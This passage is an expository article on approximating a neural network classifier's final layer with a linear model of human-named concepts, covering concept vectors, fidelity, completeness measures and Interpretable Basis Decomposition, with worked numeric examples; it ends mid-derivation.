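# Approximating a Neural Network's Decision Layer with a Linear Model of Human Concepts

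## The decision layer, concept features and the linear readout

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it a label, such as "bedroom" or "forest". It does this through many layers of arithmetic, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and the intermediate numbers have no names. A linear concept readout approximates the last part of this computation in terms a person can recognise. It predicts the decision by adding up points for properties of the input. For the label "forest", sky might add points and a floor might subtract them.

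### Activations and the head

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, write a classifier as two functions applied one after the other:

$$f(x) = h(g(x))$$

Here $x$ is the input. The function $g$ consists of all the layers up to and including a chosen layer, and its output $a = g(x)$ is the vector of that layer's activations. The remaining layers form the head, $h$, which turns the activations into one score per class. The network can be split at any layer, but much of the work on concepts splits it at the penultimate layer, just before the final one.

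Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The softmax is nonlinear, but a higher score always gives a higher probability, so the predicted label is the class with the highest score.

A head is linear if each class score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, $w_k \cdot a + b_k$ for class $k$. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal. For a linear head, this boundary is a line if there are two activations, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane if there are more. A head with additional layers can have a curved or jagged boundary that encloses a class, which a single flat boundary cannot do.

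The network as a whole is still nonlinear, because $g$ is normally a deep stack of nonlinear layers. A flat boundary in activation space therefore corresponds to a very crooked one in pixel space.

### Concept vectors and concept scores

Here, a concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an input. For images, *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) lists objects, parts of objects (a head, a leg), materials, textures, colours and properties of a whole scene (rainy). The network's activations are not labelled with concepts, so the analyst has to find where in them a concept such as "striped" is represented.

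Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and much later work builds on it. To get a vector for "striped", they collect photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, run both sets through the network, and record the activations at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. The method leaves the network unchanged, and the examples need not come from its training data. Thirty pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that arms matter to one network's "dumbbell" class.

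The method always returns a vector, even for a set of pictures with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject a concept if its measured influence on the class is inconsistent across runs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) examines another weakness, that the vector depends on which random pictures the analyst draws. Repeating the training also guards against this.

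A subtler problem is that a classifier looks for the direction that best separates two groups, which may not be the concept's direction because it may tilt to avoid noise. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested this by adding concepts to images, such as a timestamp printed on some images of skin lesions. Since they could produce the same image with and without the timestamp, they knew the true direction. A simpler vector, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector at every layer they checked, though the classifier's vector separated the groups better.

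Photographs of aeroplanes usually contain sky, so an average vector built from them points partly towards sky. Zhou and Gerych (2026) note in *ConceptBasis* that linear classifiers can also mix up concepts that often appear together. To separate them, they label every image for all 256 concepts in a fixed list and estimate the effect of each concept while holding the others constant. This alone cut the typical overlap between pairs of concept vectors from 0.171 to 0.111, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Their full method also trains a small add-on network to push the vectors further apart, but the resulting vectors were somewhat worse than plain averages at predicting whether the named concept was present (0.868 against 0.907, where 0.5 is chance). A sky detector seems to be accurate partly because it also responds to things that tend to appear with sky.

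Why a direction should represent a concept is still partly an empirical question. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this in language models. Under its assumptions about how concepts generate text, a model that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) has activations that are approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the underlying concepts. The assumptions are idealised, and the result does not guarantee that a particular human word has a clean direction in a particular network.

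A concept score measures how strongly concept $i$ is present in an input. The simplest score computed from a concept vector $v_i$ is the projection $v_i \cdot g(x)$. Zhou and Gerych subtract the projection's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that scores for different concepts share a scale. Human labels can also serve as scores, for example 1 if a picture contains sky and 0 if it doesn't, and these require no concept vector.

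An inaccurate detector gives unreliable concept scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compared linear detectors fitted to an ordinary network with a network trained from the start to predict the concepts. In one comparison, the average correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.72 for the fitted detectors and 0.84 for the network trained on the concepts. Even an accurate detector doesn't explain the decision, because it shows that information can be decoded from the model, not that the model uses it (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). For example, a network's activations may encode the grass around a St Bernard even if its head gives the grass no weight in identifying the breed.

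### The linear readout, with numbers

A linear readout connects the concept scores to the classes. For class $k$ and concepts $1$ to $m$, it predicts the score

$$\hat{s}_k(x) = \beta_{k1}c_1(x) + \beta_{k2}c_2(x) + \dots + \beta_{km}c_m(x) + \beta_{k0}$$

where $c_i(x)$ is the score of concept $i$, $\beta_{ki}$ is the weight of that concept for the class, and $\beta_{k0}$ is a constant.

In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted a readout of this kind to a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, which they grouped into indoor and outdoor. Their concept scores were human labels, 0 or 1, for 112 objects and object parts. A penalty on large weights drove all but six weights to zero. The remaining six were sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44) and building (+0.87), which count towards "outdoor", and floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61), which count towards "indoor".

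With two classes, a single score $s$ is enough, and $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts it into a probability of "outdoor". The table applies the weights for sky, tree and floor to three imaginary photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues list no constant with their weights, so the constant is set to zero here.

| Photograph | Sky | Tree | Floor | Score | Probability of "outdoor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.14 + 1.44 = 3.58 | 0.97 |
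| Bedroom, curtains closed | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.59 | 0.17 |
| Bedroom, sky through the window | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.14 − 1.59 = 0.55 | 0.63 |

With only three concepts, the readout wrongly classifies the third photograph, a bedroom, as outdoors. Adding the wall and the ceiling lowers the score to 0.55 − 1.32 − 0.61 = −1.38, a probability of 0.20, which correctly classifies the bedroom as indoors. Because the readout is linear, the presence of one concept can't change how many points another adds, so sky adds 2.14 points whether it appears over a park or through a bedroom window.

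### Where the nonlinearity sits

The final layer of many networks is already linear, so it would be wrong to describe the method, for those networks, as fitting a linear model to a nonlinear decision layer. The scene classifier that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied ends in an averaging step and one linear layer. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat a head that is linear up to the softmax as the standard setting for adding concepts to a finished network. Language models also end in a linear layer, which scores each candidate next token by multiplying the last activations by that token's row of weights. If such a network is cut at the penultimate layer, the decision boundary in activation space is already flat.

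Some networks have a nonlinear head at the usual cut. The older image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 pass their last image features through several fully connected layers to produce class scores. A linear approximation of such a head uses one fixed set of weights for a function whose slope varies with its input. Zhou, Sun and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. In one experiment, they replaced those layers with an averaging step and retrained, which gives a linear head but also a different network. Their other method keeps the head and uses its gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with each activation, as the weights. These weights are specific to each image, so two photographs of the same class can receive different explanations.

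The same difficulty arises in any network if the analyst looks for concepts at an earlier layer, since all the layers above it then belong to the head. There can be good reason to look there, because networks learn simple concepts such as colours and edges in earlier layers and abstract ones nearer the output, as Pahde and colleagues point out. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, describe the usual way to approximate a concept's weight, which is to shift the activations slightly along the concept vector, measure how far the class score moves, and average over many images. But if a concept raises the score by two points in half the images and lowers it by two in the rest, its average weight is zero, although it affects the score in every image. Zhang and colleagues chose the last layer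 because it is the only one where the weight is the same for every input. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, found experimentally that estimates of a concept's importance became more faithful towards the end of a ResNet50, a common image classifier.

Nonlinearity can also enter below the readout, in the step from activations to concept scores. In one common design, which *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) sets out, the projection onto the concept vector passes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the projection onto the sky vector rises from 3 to 6, a linear head responds to the whole change, but the concept score rises only from 0.95 to 0.998. Labels of 0 and 1 are cruder still, since a sliver of sky counts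 the same as a whole horizon. Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction, so *Cause and Effect* (2021) detects each concept with a nonlinear classifier that has the same structure as the network's remaining layers. In all these cases the readout is linear in the concept scores but not in the activations. The approximation uses the scores in place of the activations, so two images with identical concept scores must get identical predictions from the readout, even if they differ in other ways that affect the network's output.

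That last kind of error can occur even when the head is linear and the concept scores are plain projections. The readout can then be exact only if some weighted sum of the concept vectors equals the head's weight vector for the class. Otherwise there is a residual, a part of the class score that the available concepts cannot express. Madsen and colleagues avoid the approximation by design. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has a concept layer just below its linear head, so each token's score is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder.

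### Why build a readout, and how

One motive for describing a network's decisions in human concepts is to compare the grounds for a decision with those an expert would accept. Kim and colleagues did this, using only concept vectors, for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They found that a type of aneurysm doctors associate with a higher grade influenced the network's "mild" grade, and the network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. The doctor they consulted wanted to reduce the importance of these aneurysms to the mild grade.

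The other motive is to measure coverage, meaning how much of a network's output known concepts can reproduce. Ramaswamy and colleagues use a list of known concepts to reproduce a network's outputs as closely as possible, then study what remains. Researchers measure coverage with fidelity, the degree to which the readout's outputs match the network's, and completeness, the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that the concept scores can recover.

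Researchers obtain the weights in several ways. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrite the head's existing weights as a sum of concept vectors. Ramaswamy and colleagues train the readout to predict the network's own labels, whether or not they are correct. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) freezes the lower layers and trains a new, sparse linear layer on the concept scores to predict the correct labels, which replaces the old classifier with a new one.

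## Accuracy, fidelity and completeness

Fidelity and completeness differ from task accuracy, the share of inputs that a readout labels correctly. A readout can do well on one of the three measures and badly on another.

### Being right and agreeing with the network

Write $y$ for the correct label of an input $x$, $\hat{y}_f(x)$ for the network's label and $\hat{y}_r(x)$ for the readout's. Then

$$\text{task accuracy} = P[\hat{y}_r(x) = y] \qquad \text{agreement} = P[\hat{y}_r(x) = \hat{y}_f(x)]$$

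Agreement is the simplest form of fidelity. Suppose the network and the readout each sort 1,000 inputs into two classes, and the network makes 100 mistakes and the readout 150. Their agreement depends on how many of these mistakes fall on the same inputs.

| Shared mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 0 | 750 |
| 15 | 765 | 15 | 780 |
| 100 | 850 | 100 | 950 |

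The middle row is what we would expect if the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, since 10% of 15% of 1,000 is 15 shared mistakes. So 78% agreement would not be evidence that the readout had captured anything about where the network goes wrong.

High agreement between the readout and the network limits the gap in their accuracy. If they agree on 95% of inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most five percentage points. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee high agreement, because two classifiers that are each right on 900 of 1,000 inputs may agree on only 800.

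Which measure matters depends on the purpose. Kim and colleagues' network mistook some mild cases of eye disease for moderate ones. A readout that graded those cases correctly would be the better classifier, but it couldn't explain the network's mistakes. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) similarly argues that fidelity and real-world accuracy need separate tests, because a simple model that imitates a complex one may faithfully reproduce its errors.

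### Agreement on labels and R-squared on scores

Agreement takes account only of the class that comes first. To find out how closely the readout tracks the network's scores, an analyst can use R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x (s(x) - \hat{s}(x))^2}{\sum_x (s(x) - \bar{s})^2}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the network's score for a class, $\hat{s}(x)$ is the readout's, and $\bar{s}$ is the average of the network's scores. A value of 1 means an exact match, 0 means the readout does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means it does worse.

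The table shows two imaginary readouts of a network that gives each photograph a single score, positive for "outdoor" and negative for "indoor".

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Agreement | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −4 | | |
| Readout A | 4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −4 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Readout B | 10 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −10 | 100% | −1.25 |

Readout A reproduces the scores almost perfectly but puts two borderline photographs in the wrong class. Readout B multiplies every score by 2.5, which changes no label but greatly lowers the R-squared. If there are several classes, adding 5 to every class score also lowers the R-squared, although the softmax probabilities do not change.

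Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that an explanation can match most of a real network's labels without matching its scores. They tested a ResNet50 that sorts photographs into object categories. As their explanation, they took the weights of the network's own final layer, which are perfect by construction, and replaced the length of each class's weight vector with a random number. The altered weights still picked the network's class for 97.5% of images, but their ranking of the classes had almost no relation to the network's ranking (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation).

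They also tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class and a plain weighted sum as the readout. The method of Zhang and colleagues agreed with the network on 98.9% of labels, but the average gap between its class probabilities and the network's was 0.628, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses activations as a few active features, had the smallest gap, 0.195, with about the same label agreement (99.2%). Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting the gaps in both scores and probabilities. Errors in scores are hard to compare between networks because scores have no fixed scale, while probabilities mostly reflect the top class.

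The word "fidelity" can refer to any of these comparisons, or to others. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists accuracy, squared error, Pearson correlation and several others. The choice of measure matters because readout B above has a perfect Pearson correlation with the network but a negative R-squared. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), fidelity is an error, so a lower number is better.

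### Chance levels and ceilings

Suppose the network labels 920 of 1,000 photographs "outdoor". A readout with a positive constant and concept weights of zero labels every photograph "outdoor", so it agrees with the network on 92% of them, even though it contains no information about concepts.

One way to expose such a readout is to compute agreement separately for each class, which *Unifying VXAI* notes as a practice for imbalanced data. The constant readout then gets 100% for "outdoor" and 0% for "indoor". Burger's solution is a skill score, which measures improvement over an explicit reference:

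$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{readout}, \text{network})}{D(\text{reference}, \text{network})}$$

$D$ measures disagreement. Burger uses the average squared difference in probability, but the formula also works with the share of labels that differ. If a readout agrees with the network on 94% of the photographs and the constant readout agrees with it on 92%, the skill is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. R-squared has the same form, with the average score as its reference.

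The result also depends on which inputs the analyst uses. Burger trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features, chose 50 points on its decision boundary, and fitted a simple logistic model to imitate the network around each point. The average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood of a point, but only 0.258 within a short distance of the point. Only about 4% of the test samples fall that close, so the poor fit there hardly affects the overall figure. Similarly, a concept readout could have high average fidelity because of easy photographs but poor fidelity on borderline ones.

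There is also an upper limit. If the network gives different labels to two photographs with identical concept scores, the readout must miss one of them. The best possible strategy is to find, for each combination $c$ of concept scores, the label that the network gives most often:

$$\text{ceiling} = \sum_c P(c)\,\max_k P[\hat{y}_f(x) = k \mid c]$$

Suppose 100 photographs contain sky and no floor, and the network calls 90 of them "outdoor". Any function of these two concepts gives all 100 the same label, so it can agree with the network on at most 90. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured limits of this kind for their readouts, and "Training a linear model of concepts to imitate the network" gives the results.

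An agreement of 80% is therefore hard to judge by itself. If a constant readout gets 78% and the ceiling is 99%, the concepts have contributed almost nothing. If a constant readout gets 50% and the ceiling is 82%, the linear readout has recovered nearly everything its concepts allow.

### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, combine a chance level and a ceiling in one number. With $h$ for the network's head, as before, and $u$ for a function that turns concept scores back into activations, their completeness score is

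$$\eta = \frac{\sup_u P[\,y = \arg\max_k h_k(u(c(x)))\,] - a_r}{P[\,y = \arg\max_k f_k(x)\,] - a_r}$$

Yeh and colleagues compute the concept scores $c(x)$ by projecting activations onto concept vectors separately for each part of the input, such as a patch of an image or a run of words. They set projections below a threshold to zero. An image with a 7 × 7 grid of patches and 10 concepts has 490 scores, which show whether and where each concept appears.

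The function $u$ converts these scores into activations, and the original head $h$ converts the activations into class scores. The symbol $\sup_u$ means that the formula uses the best possible $u$, linear or not. In practice, Yeh and colleagues use a trained two-layer neural network with 500 hidden units. The numerator is the share of inputs for which this procedure gives the correct label $y$, minus $a_r$, the accuracy of random guessing. The denominator is the network's own accuracy, again minus $a_r$.

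In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose that no function of the concept scores can label more than 850 correctly. With two equally common classes, the completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5) = 0.875. This holds whether the predictions agree with the network's on 750 inputs or on 950, because reproducing the network's mistakes does not raise the score. Completeness can exceed 1 if $u$ corrects some of the network's errors.

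Yeh and colleagues keep the original head so that the measure reflects the network's own architecture and weights, and because training $u$ alone takes less compute. In principle, though, the head hardly restricts the result. If the head assigns some set of activations to each class, $u$ can produce any class by outputting the matching activations. In a later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) accordingly describe the first term of the numerator as the accuracy of the best possible classifier given only the concept scores. The score therefore mainly measures how much the network's activations, when expressed in terms of these concepts, reveal about the correct label.

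The value of $a_r$ also needs care when one class dominates. Suppose 92% of inputs belong to one class and the network is right on 95%. If the analyst sets $a_r$ to 0.5 because there are two classes, always predicting the more common class gets a completeness of (0.92 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5) = 0.93.

### What the completeness experiments found

Yeh and colleagues applied the score to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. Their method automatically searches for concept vectors that make completeness high, and encourages each vector to match a coherent group of examples. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. With chance at 0.5, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89, one percentage point below the network's.

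To interpret the four concepts, Yeh and colleagues looked at the ten-word passages closest to each vector. Two concepts were mostly negative. Frequent words included "worst" and "awful" in one, and "not" and "even" in the other. The other two were mostly positive, and one of them featured "excellent" and "wonderful". The concepts are close to being the two classes themselves, so it is less surprising that four are enough. When they added five passages from a single concept to the end of every test review, the average predicted score moved from 0.516 to 0.103 for the most strongly negative concept and to 0.678 for the most strongly positive one.

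The test on animal photographs was harder, with 50 species, and the network was again about 90% accurate. The method found 70 concepts, or 53 after removing near-duplicates. They included an oval head with large dark eyes, and grass, which mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Completeness was above 0.9 across a range of settings, higher than for the other discovery methods compared. Chance accuracy is 0.02 with 50 equally common classes, so a completeness of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.81. This is nine points below the network's, although the completeness score is similar to the one for film reviews.

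A third experiment used artificial images in which only 5 of 15 shapes determined the labels. Participants looked at patches representing each discovered concept and named the shape the patches shared. In this simple setting, they identified all five relevant shapes from the completeness-based method's patches, compared with an average of 2.75 to 3.9 for the other methods.

Completeness scores from different papers are not always comparable. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) reports an average completeness of 0.753 for networks that classify graphs and their nodes, but this score is the plain accuracy of a decision tree that receives the concepts as input, without subtracting chance or dividing by the network's accuracy. On a balanced two-class task with a network that is 90% accurate, an accuracy of 0.753 would give a completeness of 0.63 under the formula of Yeh and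 colleagues.

Kumar and Ahuja object that the function $u$ makes the explanation look better than it is. In their tests, $u$ had about a million trained parameters, none of which appear in the list of concepts shown to a person. If the person cannot derive the prediction from the concepts without those parameters, the explanation omits much of the computation that produces the prediction.

### A formula for a single concept

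For one yes-or-no concept and two classes, the first term of the numerator has a closed form, so nothing needs to be trained. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) prove this in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*. They replace the correct label with the network's own label because they want to measure a concept's influence on the network. For example, whether an applicant later repaid a loan doesn't matter when explaining how their profession affected the loan decision. The formula therefore gives the highest possible agreement with the network's label.

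Let the concept $c$ and the network's label $\hat{y}_f$ each be +1 or −1. Then

$$S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \bigl|E[\hat{y}_f(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\bigr| \cdot P(c(x) = \ell)$$

A function of one such concept gives one answer for all inputs with the concept and one for all inputs without it. The best answer for each group is the network's majority label. If the network outputs +1 for a share $p$ of the inputs in a group, the majority label has a share of $\max(p, 1-p) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}|2p - 1|$, where $2p - 1$ is the group's average label. Averaging the majority shares of the two groups, weighted by group size, proves the formula.

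Suppose 400 of 1,000 photographs contain sky, and the network calls 360 of them "outdoor" (+1). Of the 600 without sky, it calls 120 "outdoor". The average labels are 0.8 and −0.6, so

$$S = 0.5 + 0.5\,(0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6) = 0.84$$

Counting gives the same result. The rule "outdoor if there is sky" matches the network on 360 + 480 = 840 photographs, an agreement rate of 0.84. Correcting for a chance level of 0.5 gives (0.84 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.68.

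$S$ can also fail to reflect a concept's effect if the majority label stays the same. Suppose instead that the network labels 95% of photographs with sky "outdoor", and 60% of those without. Sky clearly makes a difference, but the majority label is "outdoor" in both groups, so $S$ is 0.74, the same as for a constant readout. A measure based on scores or probabilities would reflect the difference.

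### Missing concepts or the wrong form

With a single yes-or-no concept, a linear readout can express any rule, because one weight and one constant are enough to set the answer for each of the two cases. With two or more concepts, some rules can't be written as a weighted sum (see "Decisions in which concepts interact"). A linear readout can then fall short of the network either because the concept scores lack information that the network uses, or because they contain it in a form that a weighted sum can't use.

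To separate the two, an analyst can fit a linear readout and a flexible model, such as a small neural network, to the same concept scores and compare both with the original network on new inputs:

$$1 - F_{\text{linear}} = (1 - F_{\text{flexible}}) + (F_{\text{flexible}} - F_{\text{linear}})$$

$F$ stands for agreement. The first term on the right estimates the loss from missing concepts, and the second the loss from the linear form. Here are two imaginary cases with the same linear result:

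| Linear readout | Flexible model | Loss from missing concepts | Loss from linear form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83% | 17 points | 3 points |
| 80% | 98% | 2 points | 18 points |

In the first case, labeling more concepts makes sense, as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar recommend when completeness is low. In the second, the existing concepts are nearly sufficient, but the readout needs terms for combinations of them.

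The split is only as good as the flexible model. Kumar and Ahuja computed a completeness-style score for their perfect explanation, whose concept scores determine the network's output exactly. The trained function should have been able to reach 100% agreement, but reached only 9%. An analyst who took that figure for the ceiling would conclude that nearly all the necessary concepts were missing, when in fact none were. (The same procedure did far better with random concept vectors, which belongs with "High accuracy from meaningless concepts".)

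Leakage can cause the opposite error. It occurs when concept scores carry information about the class that isn't part of the concepts' meaning. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes models trained on complete and incomplete sets of concepts. When training put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, leakage made up for the missing concepts, and task accuracy was about the same for both sets. A high score for the flexible model therefore doesn't prove that the named concepts are sufficient.

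Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) define this split more formally in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. They measure every error against the network's outputs instead of the correct labels. The completeness error is the smallest error that any head could achieve from the concept scores. The fidelity error is the error from decoding the scores back into activations and applying the original head. It can't be smaller than the completeness error, because the decoder and original head together are one possible head on the concept scores.

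A third quantity, the additivity error, is the difference between the decoded model's output and the sum of the contributions assigned to each concept. This sum can differ from the network's output by at most the fidelity error plus the additivity error. If the decoder and the head are both linear, the additivity error is zero for the three ways of assigning contributions that Kůr and colleagues consider, so any remaining error must come from the concept scores or the decoder.

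### The linearity score

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, studied a case in which no information is missing. The networks predict a number, such as the cost of a person's medical insurance, from named quantities such as age and smoking status. Eshbaugh fitted a linear model, the surrogate, to each network's predictions, using the same inputs as the network. Any large shortfall in fidelity must then come from the linear form. The linearity score is the R-squared between the network's output $f$ and the best linear approximation $g^*$:

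$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{E[(f(x) - g^*(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

The table compares the surrogate with the network and with an ordinary linear regression on the data. The first three numeric columns show R-squared against the true outcomes, and the last shows R-squared against the network.

| Dataset | Linear regression | Network | Surrogate | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
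| Medical insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Strength of concrete | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| California house prices | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The artificial curve is $x \sin x$ plus noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. It has the same shape to the left and right of zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and captures none of its variation.

On the insurance task, the surrogate matches the network closely, with a linearity score of 0.92, but predicts the true costs no better than a linear regression fitted without access to the network. All of the network's improvement over that regression, from 0.78 to 0.87, comes from the small part of its output that the surrogate misses. Eshbaugh concludes that this nonlinear part is critical for prediction, even though its variance is small.

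This result is almost inevitable for a network that predicts well. Its output is close to the average outcome for each input, and the actual outcomes differ from that average by noise that can't be predicted from the inputs. A linear model fitted to the network's output is therefore nearly the same as one fitted to the outcomes. By the same reasoning, the linearity score should be roughly the linear regression's R-squared divided by the network's. For the last three datasets, this ratio is 0.90, 0.69 and 0.73, close to the measured scores of 0.92, 0.67 and 0.70.

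If the network is accurate, a linear readout of concepts can reach high fidelity simply because both it and the network predict the correct answer from the same obvious concepts. To check whether the readout has captured anything specific to the network, an analyst can fit a second readout to the correct labels and compare how well each matches the network, especially on inputs the network gets wrong.

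## Rewriting the final layer's weights in terms of concepts

If a network ends in a linear layer, its class scores are already weighted sums of unnamed activations. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2018, rewrites the network's own weights in terms of concept vectors. It trains only a set of concept detectors.

### Building a class out of concepts

A linear head gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot a + b_k$. The weight vector $w_k$ has one entry per activation, so it lies in the same space as the concept vectors, and Zhou and colleagues write it as

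$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + \dots + s_n q_n + r$$

Here $q_i$ is the vector of concept $i$, $s_i$ is its coefficient for this class, and $r$ is the residual, the part of the weights that the concepts don't account for. For a fixed list of concepts, the best coefficients minimize the residual's length. Finding them is an ordinary least-squares problem. If $C$ is the matrix whose columns are the concept vectors, the solution is $s = C^+ w_k$, where $C^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $C$.

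To make the result readable, Zhou and colleagues use few concepts per class and require positive coefficients, because "sofa" is easier to understand as a reason than "no sofa". They therefore build the list of concepts greedily. At each step they try every remaining candidate concept, refit all the coefficients while keeping them positive, and keep the candidate that leaves the shortest residual.

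Suppose there are two activations and the class "bedroom" has the weights (2, 1). The concept vector for "bed" is (1, 0) and the one for "pillow" is (0.8, 0.6). Alone, bed gets a coefficient of 2 and leaves a residual of length 1, while pillow gets a coefficient of 2.2 and leaves a residual of length 0.4, so the procedure picks pillow first. When it adds bed, the residual disappears, and the coefficients become 1.67 for pillow and 0.67 for bed. Bed's coefficient is lower than it would be alone because the two vectors overlap.

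The candidate concepts were 660 objects and object parts from Broden, an image collection in which people have marked the outline of each object. For each concept, Zhou and colleagues trained a linear detector to predict whether the concept was present at each position of the network's last feature map, a coarse grid laid over the image. They then subtracted the mean from each detector's weights and scaled the result to length 1, so that the size of the weights would not affect the coefficients.

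Because the coefficients must be positive, evidence against a class has to stay in the residual, as it would if a floor counted against "forest". Ramaswamy and colleagues compared this method with their own, ELUDE, which allows negative weights, on scene classes with the same 660 concepts. The concepts that raised a class's score mostly matched, such as seats and a stage for "auditorium", but ELUDE also found concepts that lowered it.

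### Splitting one prediction

Multiplying the decomposition by an image's activations splits the score in the same way:

$$w_k \cdot a + b_k = s_1 (q_1 \cdot a) + \dots + s_n (q_n \cdot a) + r \cdot a + b_k$$

The equation is exact because it includes the residual term $r \cdot a$. Without that term, it is a linear readout with concept scores $q_i \cdot a$ and weights $s_i$, and only approximates the network.

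For one photograph that a network labelled "topiary garden", Zhou and colleagues list contributions from hedge (20.99%), palm (7.57%), tail (6.60%), brush (5.72%), sculpture (5.17%), sheep (4.53%) and flower (3.44%), with a residual of 45.97%. The percentages add up to 100%, so they are shares of the score. For a "living room", the largest contributions came from wall (24.8%), sofa (9.3%) and table (6.25%), and the residual was 40.2%. A concept with a positive coefficient can lower an image's score when $q_i \cdot a$ is negative.

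The activations at this layer are averages over the positions of the feature map, so each concept's contribution is also an average over positions. Plotting the contributions at each position before averaging gives a heatmap for each concept.

Some of the splits suggest that the networks relied on odd evidence. VGG16 correctly labelled a photograph "crosswalk", but one of the top contributions came from the airplane concept. Another photograph, of a table covered with playing cards, should have been labelled "recreation room". ResNet18 labelled it "art school", with contributions from hand, paper and drawing, and VGG16 labelled it "cafeteria", with contributions from table, chair and map. Both networks seem to have mistaken the cards for some other kind of paper.

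### Heads with several layers

For a nonlinear head, Zhou and colleagues average each image's gradient over the positions of the feature map, then decompose that average instead of a fixed weight vector. As a result, even the selected concepts can differ from image to image.

The contributions also no longer have to add up to the score. Suppose the head computes $\max(0, a_1 - 2)$, so that an activation counts only above 2. At $a_1 = 3$ the score and gradient are both 1, but multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a contribution of 3. At $a_1 = 1.9$ the gradient is 0, so the explanation gives every concept zero weight, although increasing the activation past 2 would raise the score. Averaging the gradient over positions adds another error, because fully connected layers can weight the same feature differently in different parts of an image. The residual does not remove these errors,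 because it makes only the decomposition of the gradient exact.

### What a residual of 65.9% means

For a ResNet50 that classifies scenes, Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9% with the 660 concepts. They take this to suggest that most of the network's behaviour is orthogonal to the concepts. In a footnote to the ELUDE paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues cite 65.9% as the share the method explains, but in the original paper it is the share left unexplained.

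Zhou and colleagues give no formula for the figure. If it is a share of the score, like the percentages for the topiary garden, the concepts account for about 34%. If it is the length of $r$ relative to the length of $w_k$, the concepts account for about 57% of the squared length, since 1 − 0.659² ≈ 0.57. Either way, the residual does not measure fidelity.

Take a class with the weights (2, 1, 2), a vector of length 3, and two concept vectors that lie along the first two axes. The best fit is (2, 1, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 2). Its length is 2, two thirds of the whole. Now suppose the third activation is 5 for every image. The residual then adds exactly 10 to every score, and the readout

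$$\hat{s}(x) = 2a_1 + a_2 + (b + 10)$$

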